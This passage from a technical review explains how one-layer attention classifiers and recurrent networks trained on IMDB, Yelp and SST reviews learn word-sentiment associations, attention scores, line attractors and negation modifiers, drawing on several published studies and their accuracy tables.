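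### Embedding length and attention grow together

Lu and colleagues study a model in which each word has two vectors, an embedding and a separate "key". The attention score is the dot product of the key with a fixed query vector, which plays the role of p. Each sentence contains one topic word, which reveals the class, and m other words drawn at random from a large dictionary.

Their main result ties the length of a topic word's embedding to its attention score. In each small step of training, the classifier's errors move the embedding e by some amount Δe. The same errors change the attention score a by

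Δa = (e − c)·Δe

where c is the attention-weighted average of the embeddings in the sentence, and embeddings are measured in units that absorb the length of the query. If the other words' embeddings stay close to zero, c is simply q × e, with q the topic word's attention weight. So Δa = (1 − q) e·Δe, and e·Δe is the change in half the squared length of e. Adding up the steps from a start at zero gives

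a + (exp(a) − 1) / m = |e|² / 2

The identity does not contain the classifier, so it holds for any network on top of the attention layer. In a sentence with 20 other words, a topic word starts with 4.8% of the attention. Its share rises to about 22% when its embedding reaches length 2, and to about 56% at length 3.

A word's score and the length of its embedding speed up each other's growth. A longer embedding raises the score, a higher score gives the word more attention, and more attention leads to larger updates to the embedding. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained versions of the model on artificial sentences with four topics, freezing either the scores or the embeddings. The loss fell fastest in the full model, where neither was frozen.

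The feedback can also slow learning at the start of training. If a topic word's random initial embedding points away from the direction in which training will move it, the word's attention score falls at first, and the embedding then changes more slowly. In one run, the embedding grew faster than in the model with frozen scores only after about 370 passes through the data.

For a fixed linear classifier with linearly independent weight vectors, Lu and colleagues also argue that training ends with all the attention on the topic word and a loss of zero. They only sketch the proof. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they let embeddings and attention change at the same time.

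This approach instead assumes that the other words hardly change during training. Lu and colleagues justify the assumption by making each topic word far more frequent than any other word. In film reviews, topic words such as "superb" are often much rarer than other words such as "film".

The identity also fails for some real words, which explains why the attention score of "best" falls relative to that of "powerful". "Best" is frequent, so its embedding and score grow quickly at first. But about a fifth of the sentences containing it are negative, and as the model becomes more confident, the updates from these sentences cancel those from the positive ones. "Powerful" gets fewer updates, but they are all in the same direction, so its embedding keeps growing. Eventually "best" becomes less positive than the words it appears with, and its attention score drops.

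### When positive and negative words get opposite scores

Sun and Lu apply to attention scores the same term-by-term analysis that they use for polarity scores. With R reviews and scaling factor λ, a token's attention score changes at the rate

(D + E + F) / (Rλ²)

with

D = λ (p·v) × sum of y g q

E = |p|² × sum of y g q (e·v − f)

F = sum over every token in every review of y g q (e·e′)(e′·v − f)

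The notation is the same as for terms A, B and C. F comes from the movement of p and is the only term left in the setting of Theorem 4.3, where the embeddings no longer change. E comes from the movement of the token's embedding along p. It is positive for both positive and negative words, because negative words have below-average polarity but occur in reviews where y is −1.

D behaves differently because training moves the embeddings of positive words along v and those of negative words against it. If p has a component along v, this movement alone raises the attention scores of one class and lowers those of the other. D contains the scaling factor λ, so it can dominate when λ is large.

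Suppose that p has length one, that p·v is 0.1, and that a class-pure word's polarity score is 2 away from the average. Leaving F aside, the rates for positive and negative words are in these proportions:

| Scaling factor λ | Positive word | Negative word |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 + 2 = 3 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| 100 | 10 + 2 = 12 | −10 + 2 = −8 |

With λ = 10, the usual choice of √d for embeddings with 100 entries, both words gain attention. With λ = 100, the negative word's score falls below that of a neutral word. Someone using attention scores to measure importance would then conclude that "awful" matters less than "the".

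A large λ need not hurt the model's performance. Dividing by it makes all attention scores small and the attention weights nearly equal, so the model averages the polarity scores, which still have the correct signs. A very small λ is no better, because term A can then distort the polarity scores. Sun and Lu recommend a moderate λ, or a penalty that keeps p·v close to zero.

Their argument rests on the same assumptions as their analysis of polarity scores, and likewise doesn't prove that training reaches the minimum it describes.

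### Association without attention

If a model learns associations between words and outputs first, it should be able to learn them without working attention. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, using models that combine attention with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the words in order and produces a state for each position. They describe training in two stages. While attention is still roughly uniform, the model learns which input words go with which outputs. Attention then moves to the words the model already associates with the correct output.

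Most of their work concerns translation, where the outputs are words, but they treat sentiment classification as translation into a vocabulary of two labels. To analyse the first stage, they replace the network with a simple average of word embeddings. At the start of training, the association between a word and a label then grows in proportion to the word's weighted count in texts with that label, minus the average of that count over all labels. Each occurrence is weighted by one divided by the length of its text. With two labels, the result is half the length-weighted difference between positive and negative occurrences, the same quantity that determines the first step in the model of Wu and colleagues.

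They measure a position's association with the correct label as the probability the model would give that label if it attended only to that position. They trained two models on IMDB, one with its attention frozen at uniform weights and one in the normal way. In 53% of reviews, the position with the most attention in the normal model was among the top 5% of positions by association in the frozen model, compared with about 5% by chance. On the much shorter sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the figure was only 20%, compared with 8% by chance.

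For comparison, Snell and colleagues trained the normal IMDB model again from a different random start and tracked how well its attention matched that of the first run. By the time the match was as good as the frozen model's, the second run had reached 87% accuracy, close to its final 90%. This suggests that the frozen model had learned much of what determines where a normal model attends, even though its own attention was never trained.

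A model can learn word associations before it learns attention, but it can fail to learn attention without them. In one experiment, the model had to copy sequences that always contained the same 40 words in a new order. Every input word then occurred equally often with every output word, so co-occurrence counts couldn't show which words matched, and training sometimes failed. When the researchers drew the 40 words from a set of 60, training succeeded every time. In a classification experiment, they froze the word associations, and the model failed to learn attention.

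The two-stage picture is an approximation, and Snell and colleagues give cases where it fails. An LSTM can carry information about a word to other positions. In an artificial task with a single keyword, the keyword's position had a strong association early in training, but after long training under uniform attention, the last position had the strongest. Attention may also be unable to follow the associations. The model learned to copy a sequence within 300 steps but always failed to learn a fixed rearrangement of it, although the word associations were the same in both tasks. The simpler model of Wu and colleagues avoids both problems because each embedding represents just one token and the attention score does not depend on position.

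### How weak a cue attention can find

In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) ask what a model gains from selecting tokens at all. They represent each token as a vector of random noise instead of a word from a vocabulary. In positive texts, k of the T tokens also contain a fixed signal of strength θ, at positions that vary from text to text. Negative texts contain only noise.

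A linear classifier that averages the tokens dilutes the signal. Its best possible error depends on the ratio θk/√T, so with k fixed it can reach zero error on long texts only if θ grows faster than √T. Attention needs θ to be only slightly larger than √(2 log T), which is roughly the largest value that chance produces among T noise tokens. A signal above that level exceeds the noise, so softmax can put nearly all the weight on it. This advantage depends on competition between tokens, and it disappeared when Barnfield and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that weights each token separately.

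For T = 239, the two thresholds are about 15.5 and 3.3. By their formula, with balanced classes, the averaging classifier would misclassify about 46% of texts with one signal token of strength 3.3, but only about 2% of texts with 20 such tokens. Reviews usually contain many sentiment words, so they are closer to the second case, which may be why bag-of-words models already do so well on them. Selection should help most with reviews whose verdict is in a single phrase.

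Barnfield and colleagues also prove that the model can learn this selection in two gradient steps, starting with both p and v at zero. The first step partially aligns v with the signal and leaves p at zero. The second aligns p with the signal, and the more training texts there are relative to d, the closer this alignment is to perfect. Their model learns the association in the output vector v, whereas Wu and colleagues fix the output vector and learn the association in the embeddings. In both models, p needs a second update because there are no differences in polarity to use in the first.

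The alignment can have the wrong sign. If the first step on v is too large, the model already classifies the positive texts with high confidence, so they contribute little to the second step. The negative texts then dominate that step and turn p away from the signal. A poorly aligned p can make the attention model less accurate than plain averaging.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

| Account | Where association is stored | Where selection is stored | Assumed texts | Kind of support |
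|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | embeddings | p, trained afterwards | one class-pure word per review, all others exactly neutral | proof, if the direction of p converges |
| Lu and colleagues | embeddings | keys | one frequent topic word per sentence, other words hardly change | derived identity, sketch of convergence |
| Sun and Lu | embeddings and v | embeddings and p | class-pure and neutral words, symmetric corpus | signs of the updates near a minimum |
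| Snell and colleagues | LSTM and output layer | attention layer | real texts, with word information staying in place | experiments and an approximation |
| Barnfield and colleagues | v | p | noise, with a signal in positive texts only | proof for large d and many texts |

All five analyses start from nearly uniform attention, and in each, words become associated with a class before attention selects them. In the one-layer classifiers, this happens because p gets no useful gradient until the tokens in a review differ in polarity, regardless of the assumptions about the texts. The two processes need not occur in separate phases, however, since in ordinary training the embeddings continue to change while attention sharpens, as they do in the analyses by Lu and colleagues and by Sun and Lu.

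The accounts are less conclusive about which words end up with the most attention. Wu and colleagues make assumptions that rule out competition between a frequent word and a purer one. Lu and colleagues observe this competition, and in their example the purer word ends up with more attention, but only after long training and only if it is frequent enough to learn from. A model whose training stops early could therefore still favour words like "best".

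None of these derivations uses a word's meaning, so a director's name that had the same counts as "superb" and appeared alongside similar words would gain attention in the same way.

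## Measurements in small attention models trained on reviews

The theories predict that positive and negative words end up with polarity scores of opposite sign, and that both get higher attention scores than neutral words. Sun and Lu tested these predictions on IMDB in 2020, and Wu and colleagues tested them on IMDB and Yelp in 2025. Lu and colleagues (2021) tracked the attention scores of individual words during training on SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). All three groups trained the embeddings on the labeled texts instead of using pretrained ones.

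| | Wu and colleagues | Sun and Lu | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | IMDB and Yelp reviews | IMDB reviews, SST sentences | SST-2 sentences |
| Entries per embedding | 2,048 | 100 | 200 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Adagrad | plain gradient descent |
| Words compared by | posterior difference | three groups based on posterior difference | purity and number of occurrences |

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into training steps. AdamW and Adagrad adjust the step size separately for each parameter, which affects the role of word frequency.

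### Scores after training

The proofs of Wu and colleagues cover one step on the embeddings, followed by training p alone, with v fixed throughout. But in their experiments, they trained the embeddings, p and v together for 500 passes through the data, in batches of 128 reviews. They started with a step size of 0.01 and divided it by 10 after 100 passes and again after 200.

They trained on the cleaned reviews described earlier, using a random sample of the Yelp reviews to match the size of IMDB. The order of the cleaning steps may make some counts less precise. They reduced words to their stems before splitting the text with the tokenizer of BERT, a pretrained language model whose vocabulary comes from ordinary, unstemmed text. A stem such as "terribl" is probably missing from that vocabulary, in which case the tokenizer breaks it into pieces that other words share. Some points in the plots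 may therefore represent word fragments.

The plots show each token's polarity score and attention score against its posterior difference, which measures how much more often the token occurs in positive than in negative reviews. Wu and colleagues describe the polarity score as proportional to this difference and the attention score as proportional to its absolute value. They judge the agreement with their theory "excellent" by eye and give no correlation coefficient. The attention result extends the theory, because Theorem 4.3 covers only words that occur in one class and words that are exactly neutral, not the many words in between.

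As a control, they generated artificial texts of 256 tokens, choosing each token's association with the classes. Of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, 964 are neutral. The other 1,084 favour one class at eight levels of strength, with posterior differences from 0.10 to 0.96. (The group sizes printed in the paper add up to 510 tokens too few, probably because of a misprint in an exponent.) An average text contains only about 13 of these associated tokens. None of them occurs exclusively in one class, and a text often contains tokens that favour the wrong class, so the artificial texts violate the assumption of Theorem 4.3 much as real reviews do. After 196 training passes, the polarity scores clearly separated positive from negative tokens, the neutral tokens clustered around zero, and tokens with stronger associations had higher attention scores.

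The one-layer model has little flexibility because its output depends on just two numbers per token, the polarity score and the attention score, whatever the size of its embeddings. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained a two-layer model. Its first layer adds to each embedding a weighted average of all the embeddings in the review, with more weight on similar ones, and then rescales the result. The second layer works like the original model. A token's contribution now depends on the words around it, which makes individual reviews much easier to fit.

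The loss at convergence was on the order of 10⁻⁵ for the two-layer model and 10⁻¹ for the one-layer model. A loss of 0.1 means the model typically gives the correct label a probability of about 90%, while a loss of 10⁻⁵ means 99.999%. Wu and colleagues report no test accuracies, so the two-layer model's better fit may be partly memorisation of the training reviews.

Even so, the plots for the two models look much alike. This is partly to be expected, because the embeddings are nearly perpendicular at random initialization. The average of a few hundred of them is then a very short vector, so the first layer initially changes little about an embedding except its scale.

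Sun and Lu had earlier found the same pattern with a coarser comparison. They trained on 17,212 IMDB reviews and sorted words into positive, negative and neutral groups. They used the 0.5 threshold mentioned earlier for positive and negative words. Neutral words had a posterior difference between −0.1 and 0.1 and counts in the two classes that differed by less than five. With a scaling factor of 10, polarity scores ranged from roughly −15 to 20 and were generally positive for positive words, negative for negative words, and near zero for neutral words. Attention scores ranged from roughly −2 to 2 and were generally higher for positive and negative words than for neutral ones.

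The definition of the neutral group makes this test easier to pass than it looks. For a word that occurs 1,000 times and has no association with either class, chance typically produces a difference of about 32 between the two counts. Only about one in eight such words would meet the limit of five, while a word that occurs once in each class always meets it. The neutral group must therefore consist largely of rare words, whose embeddings have barely moved from their small starting values during training. Their scores would be near zero even if the model had learned nothing about neutral words in general. Wu and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their later experiments by using a cut-off of 50 occurrences. Their plots also include words with moderate associations, which Sun and Lu did not examine.

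Neither study quantifies how closely learned scores match word counts, but Snell and colleagues do so for a related model, their LSTM with attention frozen at uniform weights. They compared it with a simple classifier that averages word embeddings, whose learned word scores approach the weights of a bag-of-words logistic regression. Although the LSTM can use word order and the simple classifier cannot, the two learned similar associations on long reviews. In 82% of IMDB reviews, the position that the LSTM associated most strongly with the correct label was among the top 5% by the simple classifier's scores. On the short sentences of SST, the figure was 34%.

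The attention scores on IMDB are also far from the limit that Theorem 4.3 describes when the model is trained normally. In a review of average length (183 words in Sun and Lu's data), even a word with a score of 2, near the top of the range, gets only about 4% of the attention if the other words are neutral, so the model still averages over many words. In an average SST sentence of 18 words, the same score would give a word about 30%.

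A word can also get a large attention weight without a high attention score. In the SST test set, Sun and Lu found neutral words with unusually large weights, such as "progress" in the three-word text "is this progress". All three words had negative attention scores, but "progress" had the highest, so it got the largest weight. This is why Sun and Lu prefer attention scores as a measure of a word's general importance.

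### What selective attention adds to accuracy

A model could assign high attention scores to sentiment words without becoming much more accurate. One way to check is to vary λ, the scaling factor by which Sun and Lu divide the attention scores, because a very large λ makes attention nearly uniform. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the basic model, which attends directly to word embeddings, and for a version that first passes the embeddings through an LSTM.

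| Scaling factor λ | IMDB, basic model | IMDB, with LSTM | SST, basic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.5 | 87.7 | 55.3 |
| 1 | 79.5 | 88.2 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 82.2 |
| 20 | 89.6 | 88.1 | 81.4 |
| 50 | 89.8 | 87.2 | 80.8 |
| 100 | 89.3 | 88.3 | 81.2 |
| 10,000 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 79.6 |

On IMDB, the basic model was as accurate with λ = 10,000 as with λ = 10, and half a point below the best result. With 4,363 test reviews, chance typically moves an accuracy near 89% by about half a point, and Sun and Lu report only one run per setting. Selective attention therefore had no measurable benefit on these reviews. Averaging polarity scores was enough, which fits the strong results of bag-of-words models on the same corpus.

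At the other end of the table, where the dot products are divided by 0.001, selection lowers accuracy to 55.5%, only slightly better than guessing. Sun and Lu started each embedding entry at a random value between −0.1 and 0.1. If p starts with entries of the same size, the dot products have a typical size of 0.03, and dividing them by 0.001 gives 33. Softmax then gives nearly all the attention in a review to one arbitrary word before the model has associated any word with a class. The other words get almost no gradient, so the model has little chance to correct the choice. This reverses the order in the theory, where association comes before selection.

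The LSTM version still reached 87.7% with λ = 0.001. Each LSTM state contains information about other words in the review, so a model that attends to one arbitrary position can use information from much of the text.

Sun and Lu also confirmed that a large λ can give positive and negative words very different attention scores. With λ = 100 on SST, positive words scored lower than neutral ones, while the polarity scores still had the correct signs and were larger than with λ = 10. Accuracy remained at 81.2%. The attention scores all lay between roughly −0.05 and 0.1, so the largest weight in a sentence was at most about 16% above the smallest, and the misleading ranking by attention score hardly affected the predictions. When Sun and Lu added a penalty that keeps p·v small, positive and negative words both scored above neutral ones again, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

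In experiments on SST-2, Lu and colleagues likewise found that more selective attention does not always come with better predictions. They trained two models that differ only in whether the linear classifier, which turns the attention-weighted average into a prediction, is fixed or trainable. Test accuracy was 76.68% with the fixed classifier and 79.59% with the trainable one. Attention was much more selective in the less accurate model, where the attention scores of the leading words rose to about 3, compared with about 0.6 in the other.

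Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's capacity. A trainable classifier can reduce the errors by changing its own weights, so the embeddings receive weaker gradients and stay shorter. The attention scores also stay lower, because of the identity that ties them to embedding length. When the classifier is fixed, only the embeddings and the attention can change to reduce the errors. The lower accuracy may not come from the selection itself, since fixing the classifier also restricts the model in other ways.

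Some evidence suggests that selection helps more with short texts. On SST, Sun and Lu's basic model reached 82.2% with λ = 10 and 79.6% with nearly uniform attention. That gap is about twice what one would typically see by chance with 1,821 test sentences, but λ = 10 was also the best of seven settings.

A more recent experiment on short texts points in the same direction, although it is not a replication of the earlier ones. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagonalized Attention for Individualized Regression*, trained models on 3,000 comments about films, products, shops and restaurants. They represented each token by a vector of 1,024 numbers from a pretrained language model, so the vectors contained information about the words before the classifier saw any labels. For a token with the row vector x, their attention score is

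x W xᵀ

where W is a trained matrix. This score is the same for x and −x. A positive and a negative word whose vectors point in opposite directions can therefore both get high scores, whereas a dot product with a single vector p would raise one and lower the other.

Peng and colleagues split the comments at random 100 times and tested on a fifth of them each time. On average, their model classified more comments correctly than standard attention did. A version with one set of attention weights did better than a version with several, which suggests that one or two words often determine the sentiment of a short comment. However, they compared two kinds of attention, so the result does not show how much either improves on a plain average of the same vectors.

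Peng and colleagues also report that their model mostly selects words that express sentiment and match the label of the comment. The evidence that the words match the label is weak, because they counted a selected token as positive or negative according to the label of the comment it came from, which made some agreement inevitable.

### Frequent words first, purer words later

Lu and colleagues recorded the scores throughout training on SST-2 to track changes in attention that measurements at the end of training cannot show. In a sentence that contains both "best" and "powerful", "best" got more attention at first, but "powerful" got more later. This happened with both the fixed and the trainable classifier.

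"Best" starts ahead of "powerful" because it is more frequent, then falls back as the negative sentences containing it come to cancel the positive ones. The size of both effects can be calculated from the word counts. Each sentence pulls on its words in proportion to g, the probability the model gives to the wrong label. At the start, g is one half for every sentence, so the net pull, ignoring attention weights, is 39 on "best" and 18 on "powerful".

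The net pull on "best" falls to zero once g is about four times as high in the word's negative sentences as in its positive ones (for example, 0.41 and 0.10). At g = 0.10, the pull on "powerful" is still 3.6 in the original direction.

Training was slow. Lu and colleagues stopped training early once the results no longer improved, but the run with the fixed classifier still took about 20,000 passes through the data, and the run with the trainable classifier took about 12,500.

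The identity between embedding length and attention score was also tested on real text. Most of the 50 words with the highest scores at the end of training followed the predicted curve closely, including "stupid", "suffers" and "worst". The exceptions tended to come in pairs of a frequent word with lower purity and a rarer word with higher purity, such as "best" and "powerful". The theory predicts a faster rise in attention than occurs for the rarer word, and does not predict the late decline for the frequent word.

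To see whether the switch is general, Lu and colleagues recorded the word with the highest attention score in every training sentence at different stages of training. At first these words were mostly frequent and had low purity, but their average frequency later fell and their average purity rose. In sentences that contain one of the model's top five words, such as "solid" or "mess", the purity of the highest-scoring word ended up close to one. The average across all sentences remained lower because some sentences contain no pure word that is frequent enough for the model to learn.

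The beginning of these curves is weak evidence about learning. In their main set-up, Lu and colleagues started all attention scores at zero and broke ties at random, so the first "attended" words are random words from the sentences. A random word in a sentence is usually a common one with little class association. Individual pairs such as "best" and "powerful", where both words are clearly associated with the positive class, are better evidence of an early preference for frequent words.

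It is less clear whether the same competition occurs in models trained on full reviews, because the experiments on IMDB and Yelp did not measure it. According to the lemma of Wu and colleagues, the first change in a word's polarity score is proportional to α, which grows with frequency. In an earlier version of their abstract, they related the alignment of the embeddings to how often a token appears. They tightened this to "average signed frequency" in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In their conference slides, they go further and define a word's importance as the plain difference between its counts in the two classes.

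Yet all their plots use the posterior difference, in which frequency cancels out. The synthetic control cannot show the effect of frequency either, because all its class-associated tokens have the same expected frequency. Its neutral tokens are about 21 times as frequent, according to the published sampling formula, but both measures are close to zero for them. The control shows that scores follow purity when frequency is constant, but the effect of raw frequency in real reviews remains untested.

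If polarity scores in trained models were proportional to α, the plots for real reviews should look like a wide fan, since two words with the same posterior difference can differ a hundredfold in frequency. If the scores were instead nearly proportional to the posterior difference, word frequency would have little effect on them by the end of training. There are two reasons to expect at least some shift toward this second pattern.

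One is long training itself. If a word is the only evidence in the reviews where it occurs, logistic regression stops changing its weight at a value of

log(c₊ / c₋)

The final weight of "best" is about 1.4, whether the word occurs 128 or 12,800 times. In real reviews, other words also contribute to the prediction, but a word's frequency still mainly affects how soon its weight gets near its final value.

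The other reason is that the optimizer, AdamW, divides each step by the recent typical size of the gradient. If a word occurs in a small fraction r of the training batches, its average gradient is proportional to r times its posterior difference, and the typical size of its gradient is proportional to √r. The average step is therefore roughly proportional to √r times the posterior difference. Since r is proportional to the word's total count n, the average step is roughly proportional to (c₊ − c₋)/√n, which is the z-statistic rather than α. Adagrad, which Sun and Lu used, divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, which discounts frequency in much the same way.

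By this estimate, the head start of "best" over "powerful" would shrink from a factor of 2.2 under plain gradient descent to about 1.15 under AdamW or Adagrad. The long early phase in which frequent words attract the most attention may thus be partly due to Lu and colleagues' use of plain gradient descent. Most practical models use adaptive optimizers such as AdamW.

One could test this directly in the existing models by comparing the polarity and attention scores of words with nearly the same posterior difference but different frequencies, at several points in training. If polarity scores were strictly proportional to α, a word that occurs 5,000 times would have a hundred times the score of one that occurs 50 times, whereas if they were strictly proportional to the posterior difference, the two scores would be equal.

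## Word order and context in recurrent and pretrained models

Unlike the one-layer attention models, recurrent networks and pretrained language models can use word order and context, so "good" can count towards a positive review in one sentence and against it in another. Researchers have measured fairly precisely how much of a recurrent network's behaviour a single weight per word can explain, but the evidence for pretrained models is much less complete.

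### Word pushes along a line

A recurrent network updates its hidden state h after each token of a review. This state is a vector that holds all the network retains of the review so far. A linear readout turns the last state into the output f = w·h + b. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of recurrent network on IMDB, Yelp and SST. These included the LSTM, the related but simpler GRU, and the plain ("vanilla") recurrent network.

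The individual entries of the hidden state look chaotic, but in the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three directions account for about 90% of their combined variation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for fixed points, which are states that barely change when the network receives an input of zeros. They found about 500, which lie along a single curve in the direction of the readout vector w.

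Such a curve is called a line attractor. A state near the line quickly returns to it and then stays in place until the network reads an informative word. The state's position on the line is the network's running prediction. "Delicious" pushes the state towards the positive end and "mediocre" towards the negative end, while neutral words hardly move it.

To measure the push of each word, Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearized the network, which means replacing its update rule near a fixed point with a linear approximation:

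1. Choose a fixed point h*, and write Δh for the difference between the current state and h*.
2. Compute two matrices of derivatives at h*. The matrix J_rec describes how the next state responds to small changes in the current one, and J_inp how it responds to the embedding x of the next token. The update is then approximately

   next Δh = J_rec Δh + J_inp x

3. Follow a single word to the end of the review. If k more tokens come after it, its contribution to the final state is J_recᵏ J_inp x.
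4. Split J_rec into modes, each with a direction r along which every step multiplies the state's deviation by a fixed number λ. The word's contribution becomes

   sum over modes of λᵏ (ℓ·J_inp x) r

   where the vector ℓ extracts the part of the input that belongs to the mode.

If |λ| is below one, the mode fades with a time constant of 1/|ln|λ|| tokens. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode has a time constant of roughly 1,000 tokens, the next two have time constants of roughly 100, and the others fade faster. The Yelp reviews average about 175 words, so by the end of an average review, the first word would keep about 84% of its effect on the slowest mode but only 17% on the next two.

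The slowest mode points along the line of fixed points. A word's push is therefore the single number ℓ₁·J_inp x, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues call its input projection. If this were the only mode and its λ were exactly one, the output for a whole review would be

f ≈ constant + (w·r₁) × sum of the pushes of all its words

This is a bag-of-words model, with (w·r₁)(ℓ₁·J_inp x) as the weight of each word.

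To check the pushes, the researchers averaged them over 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, grouped by their weights in a bag-of-words logistic regression. The test therefore compares the network with the simplest model of class association. At fixed points all along the line, positive and negative words pushed in opposite directions, and neutral words had pushes near zero. The comparison covers only three groups, so it doesn't show that the pushes are proportional to the weights.

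The approximation predicts one step of the network fairly well, with a typical error of about 10% of the hidden state's length, though this could still be large compared with the push of a single word. Over many steps, the errors accumulate and the predicted states drift from the real ones. The linearized LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the failure comes from accumulated error rather than a need for a nonlinear model. The word pushes describe the main mechanism, but their sum does not reproduce the network's output.

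The same structure appeared in nearly every combination of network and corpus. In *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023) used a different method and also found line attractors. They trained one network to imitate 20 GRUs that had learned from different amounts of IMDB data. Its line attractors were shorter and thicker when it imitated GRUs trained on half of the data than when it imitated those trained on all of it. The two studies are not fully independent, since David Sussillo is an author of both.

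### From two classes to five stars

A line is enough for two classes because the network only has to keep one running total. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained networks to predict a Yelp review's star rating, from one to five. The hidden states of these networks lay close to a plane, with two slow modes instead of one. One dimension roughly corresponded to how positive a word is and the other to how intense it is. "Horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for a middling score.

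Word counts predict this geometry. Aitken and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in the reviews of each class, then computed how many dimensions are needed to describe the differences between words. For star ratings from one to five, two dimensions captured more than 95% of the variation in the counts. News articles sorted into three unordered topics also required two dimensions, and the network's states filled a triangle with one topic at each corner.

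This is strong evidence that recurrent networks learn class association from the corpus, because the counts predict the shape of a trained network's states. It also shows that two-class measures can miss informative words. A word like "okay" could have a posterior difference near zero and still be very informative about a three-star review. Two-class corpora usually leave those reviews out, so "okay" may look irrelevant only because of how researchers chose the labels.

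### What word order adds

Adding up a fixed contribution from each word cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of the Yelp test reviews and gave them to a GRU trained on normal text. Its accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points from 95.84%, to near the level of a bag-of-words model. The LSTM lost a similar amount, but the vanilla RNN lost almost nothing, so it had apparently learned little about word order.

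The 4 points somewhat overstate what order contributes. Subtracting them from the GRU's accuracy would leave about 92%, below the bag-of-words model's 93.57%. This is probably because shuffling also creates false context, for example by moving the "not" in "not bad" in front of "delicious". The 2.3-point difference between the two models on normal text is a fairer estimate. The GRU makes about 35% fewer errors than the bag-of-words model, but the bag-of-words model already achieves 95% of the GRU's improvement over guessing.

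To see how the GRU uses context, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first trained a network on a toy language in which "extremely" doubles the value of the next word and "not" reverses the values of the next four. Words with a sentiment of their own moved the network's state along the line. The two modifiers moved it off the line, where the matrix J_inp is different, so the next word has a different effect. The modifier's effect ends when the state returns to the line.

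They then looked for modifiers in the GRU trained on Yelp by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_inp. Most words changed it very little. Those that changed it most included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two" and "worst". The effect of "zero" makes sense because the word often comes before "stars" in reviews.

For each modifier they computed the change in the effect of a following word x,

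change in effect = w·(J_inp after the modifier − J_inp on the line) x

for 100 positive and 100 negative words. After "the", the change was close to zero. After "extremely", positive words became more positive and negative words more negative. "Not" had the opposite effect on both groups.

Nearly all modifiers move the state within the same two dimensions, which account for 96.2% of the variation in the states that follow modifiers. Negations lie in one part of this plane and intensifiers in another. Their effects fade with average time constants of 2.6 tokens in one dimension and 4.3 in the other. At the slower rate, about 31% of a modifier's effect remains after five tokens and 10% after ten.

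Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tested whether the GRU needs this mechanism by removing the part of the state in the main modifier dimensions at every step. This lowered accuracy as much as shuffling the words did, while removing three random dimensions had a negligible effect. Individual words still pushed the state, but "not" no longer changed the effect of "awesome" as it should.

A word's position in the review also matters a little. The GRU's initial state has much the same effect as an intensifier, so the first words of a review count for more. The last words also count for more, because part of a word's initial effect fades over the next 50 tokens or so. Removing the emphasis on the beginning lowered test accuracy by 0.17 points, and removing the emphasis on the end lowered it by 0.05 points.

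### Rebuilding the recurrent network from word weights

If modifiers account for most of what the GRU does beyond counting words, adding them to a bag-of-words model should close most of the gap. In the simplest version that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built, a modifier rescales the weight β of a word that comes s tokens later:

effective weight = β × (1 + a exp(−s/τ))

Training sets the strength a and the time constant τ for each of 400 modifiers. For example, if "not" had a = −2 and τ = 4.3, the effective weight of "good" would be −0.59β directly after "not", 0.21β four tokens after it, and 0.80β ten tokens after it.

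A more flexible version gives each word additional weights that apply only after modifiers. "Zero" can then strongly change the contribution of "stars" even if "stars" has little weight by itself. The full version also adjusts for the beginning and end of the review. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| with modifiers that rescale word weights | 94.76 | 89.90 |
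| with additional word weights after modifiers | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| with beginning and end effects as well | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| Vanilla recurrent network | 92.96 | 89.55 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |

On Yelp, the full version closes 90% of the gap between the bag-of-words model and the GRU, and nearly all of this improvement comes from modifiers. This is consistent with the improvement Zhang and colleagues achieved on Yelp by counting short phrases.

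The results for IMDB are less clear. The GRU is barely better than the plain bag-of-words model, and the full word-weight model beats the GRU by more than a percentage point. The LSTM is the most accurate, and the word-weight model closes only about 60% of the gap between the plain bag-of-words model and the LSTM. In the 2019 study, the bag-of-words model beat all four recurrent networks on IMDB, with 88.5% accuracy against 86.9% to 88.0%. The LSTM's accuracy rose by almost five points between the two studies, so these comparisons depend heavily on how well the researchers trained each network.

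There is good evidence that a Yelp GRU mostly adds up word weights and adjusts them for a few nearby modifiers. The word-weight model is as accurate as the GRU, though equal accuracy alone does not prove that the two make the same decisions for the same reasons. The word-weight model was also designed from measurements inside the GRU, and removing the corresponding dimensions from the GRU had the expected effect.

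### Sentiment in language models before any labels

The classifiers discussed so far learn sentiment from labelled reviews. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of ordinary text, so it may already represent "awful" and "wonderful" as opposites before training on labelled reviews.

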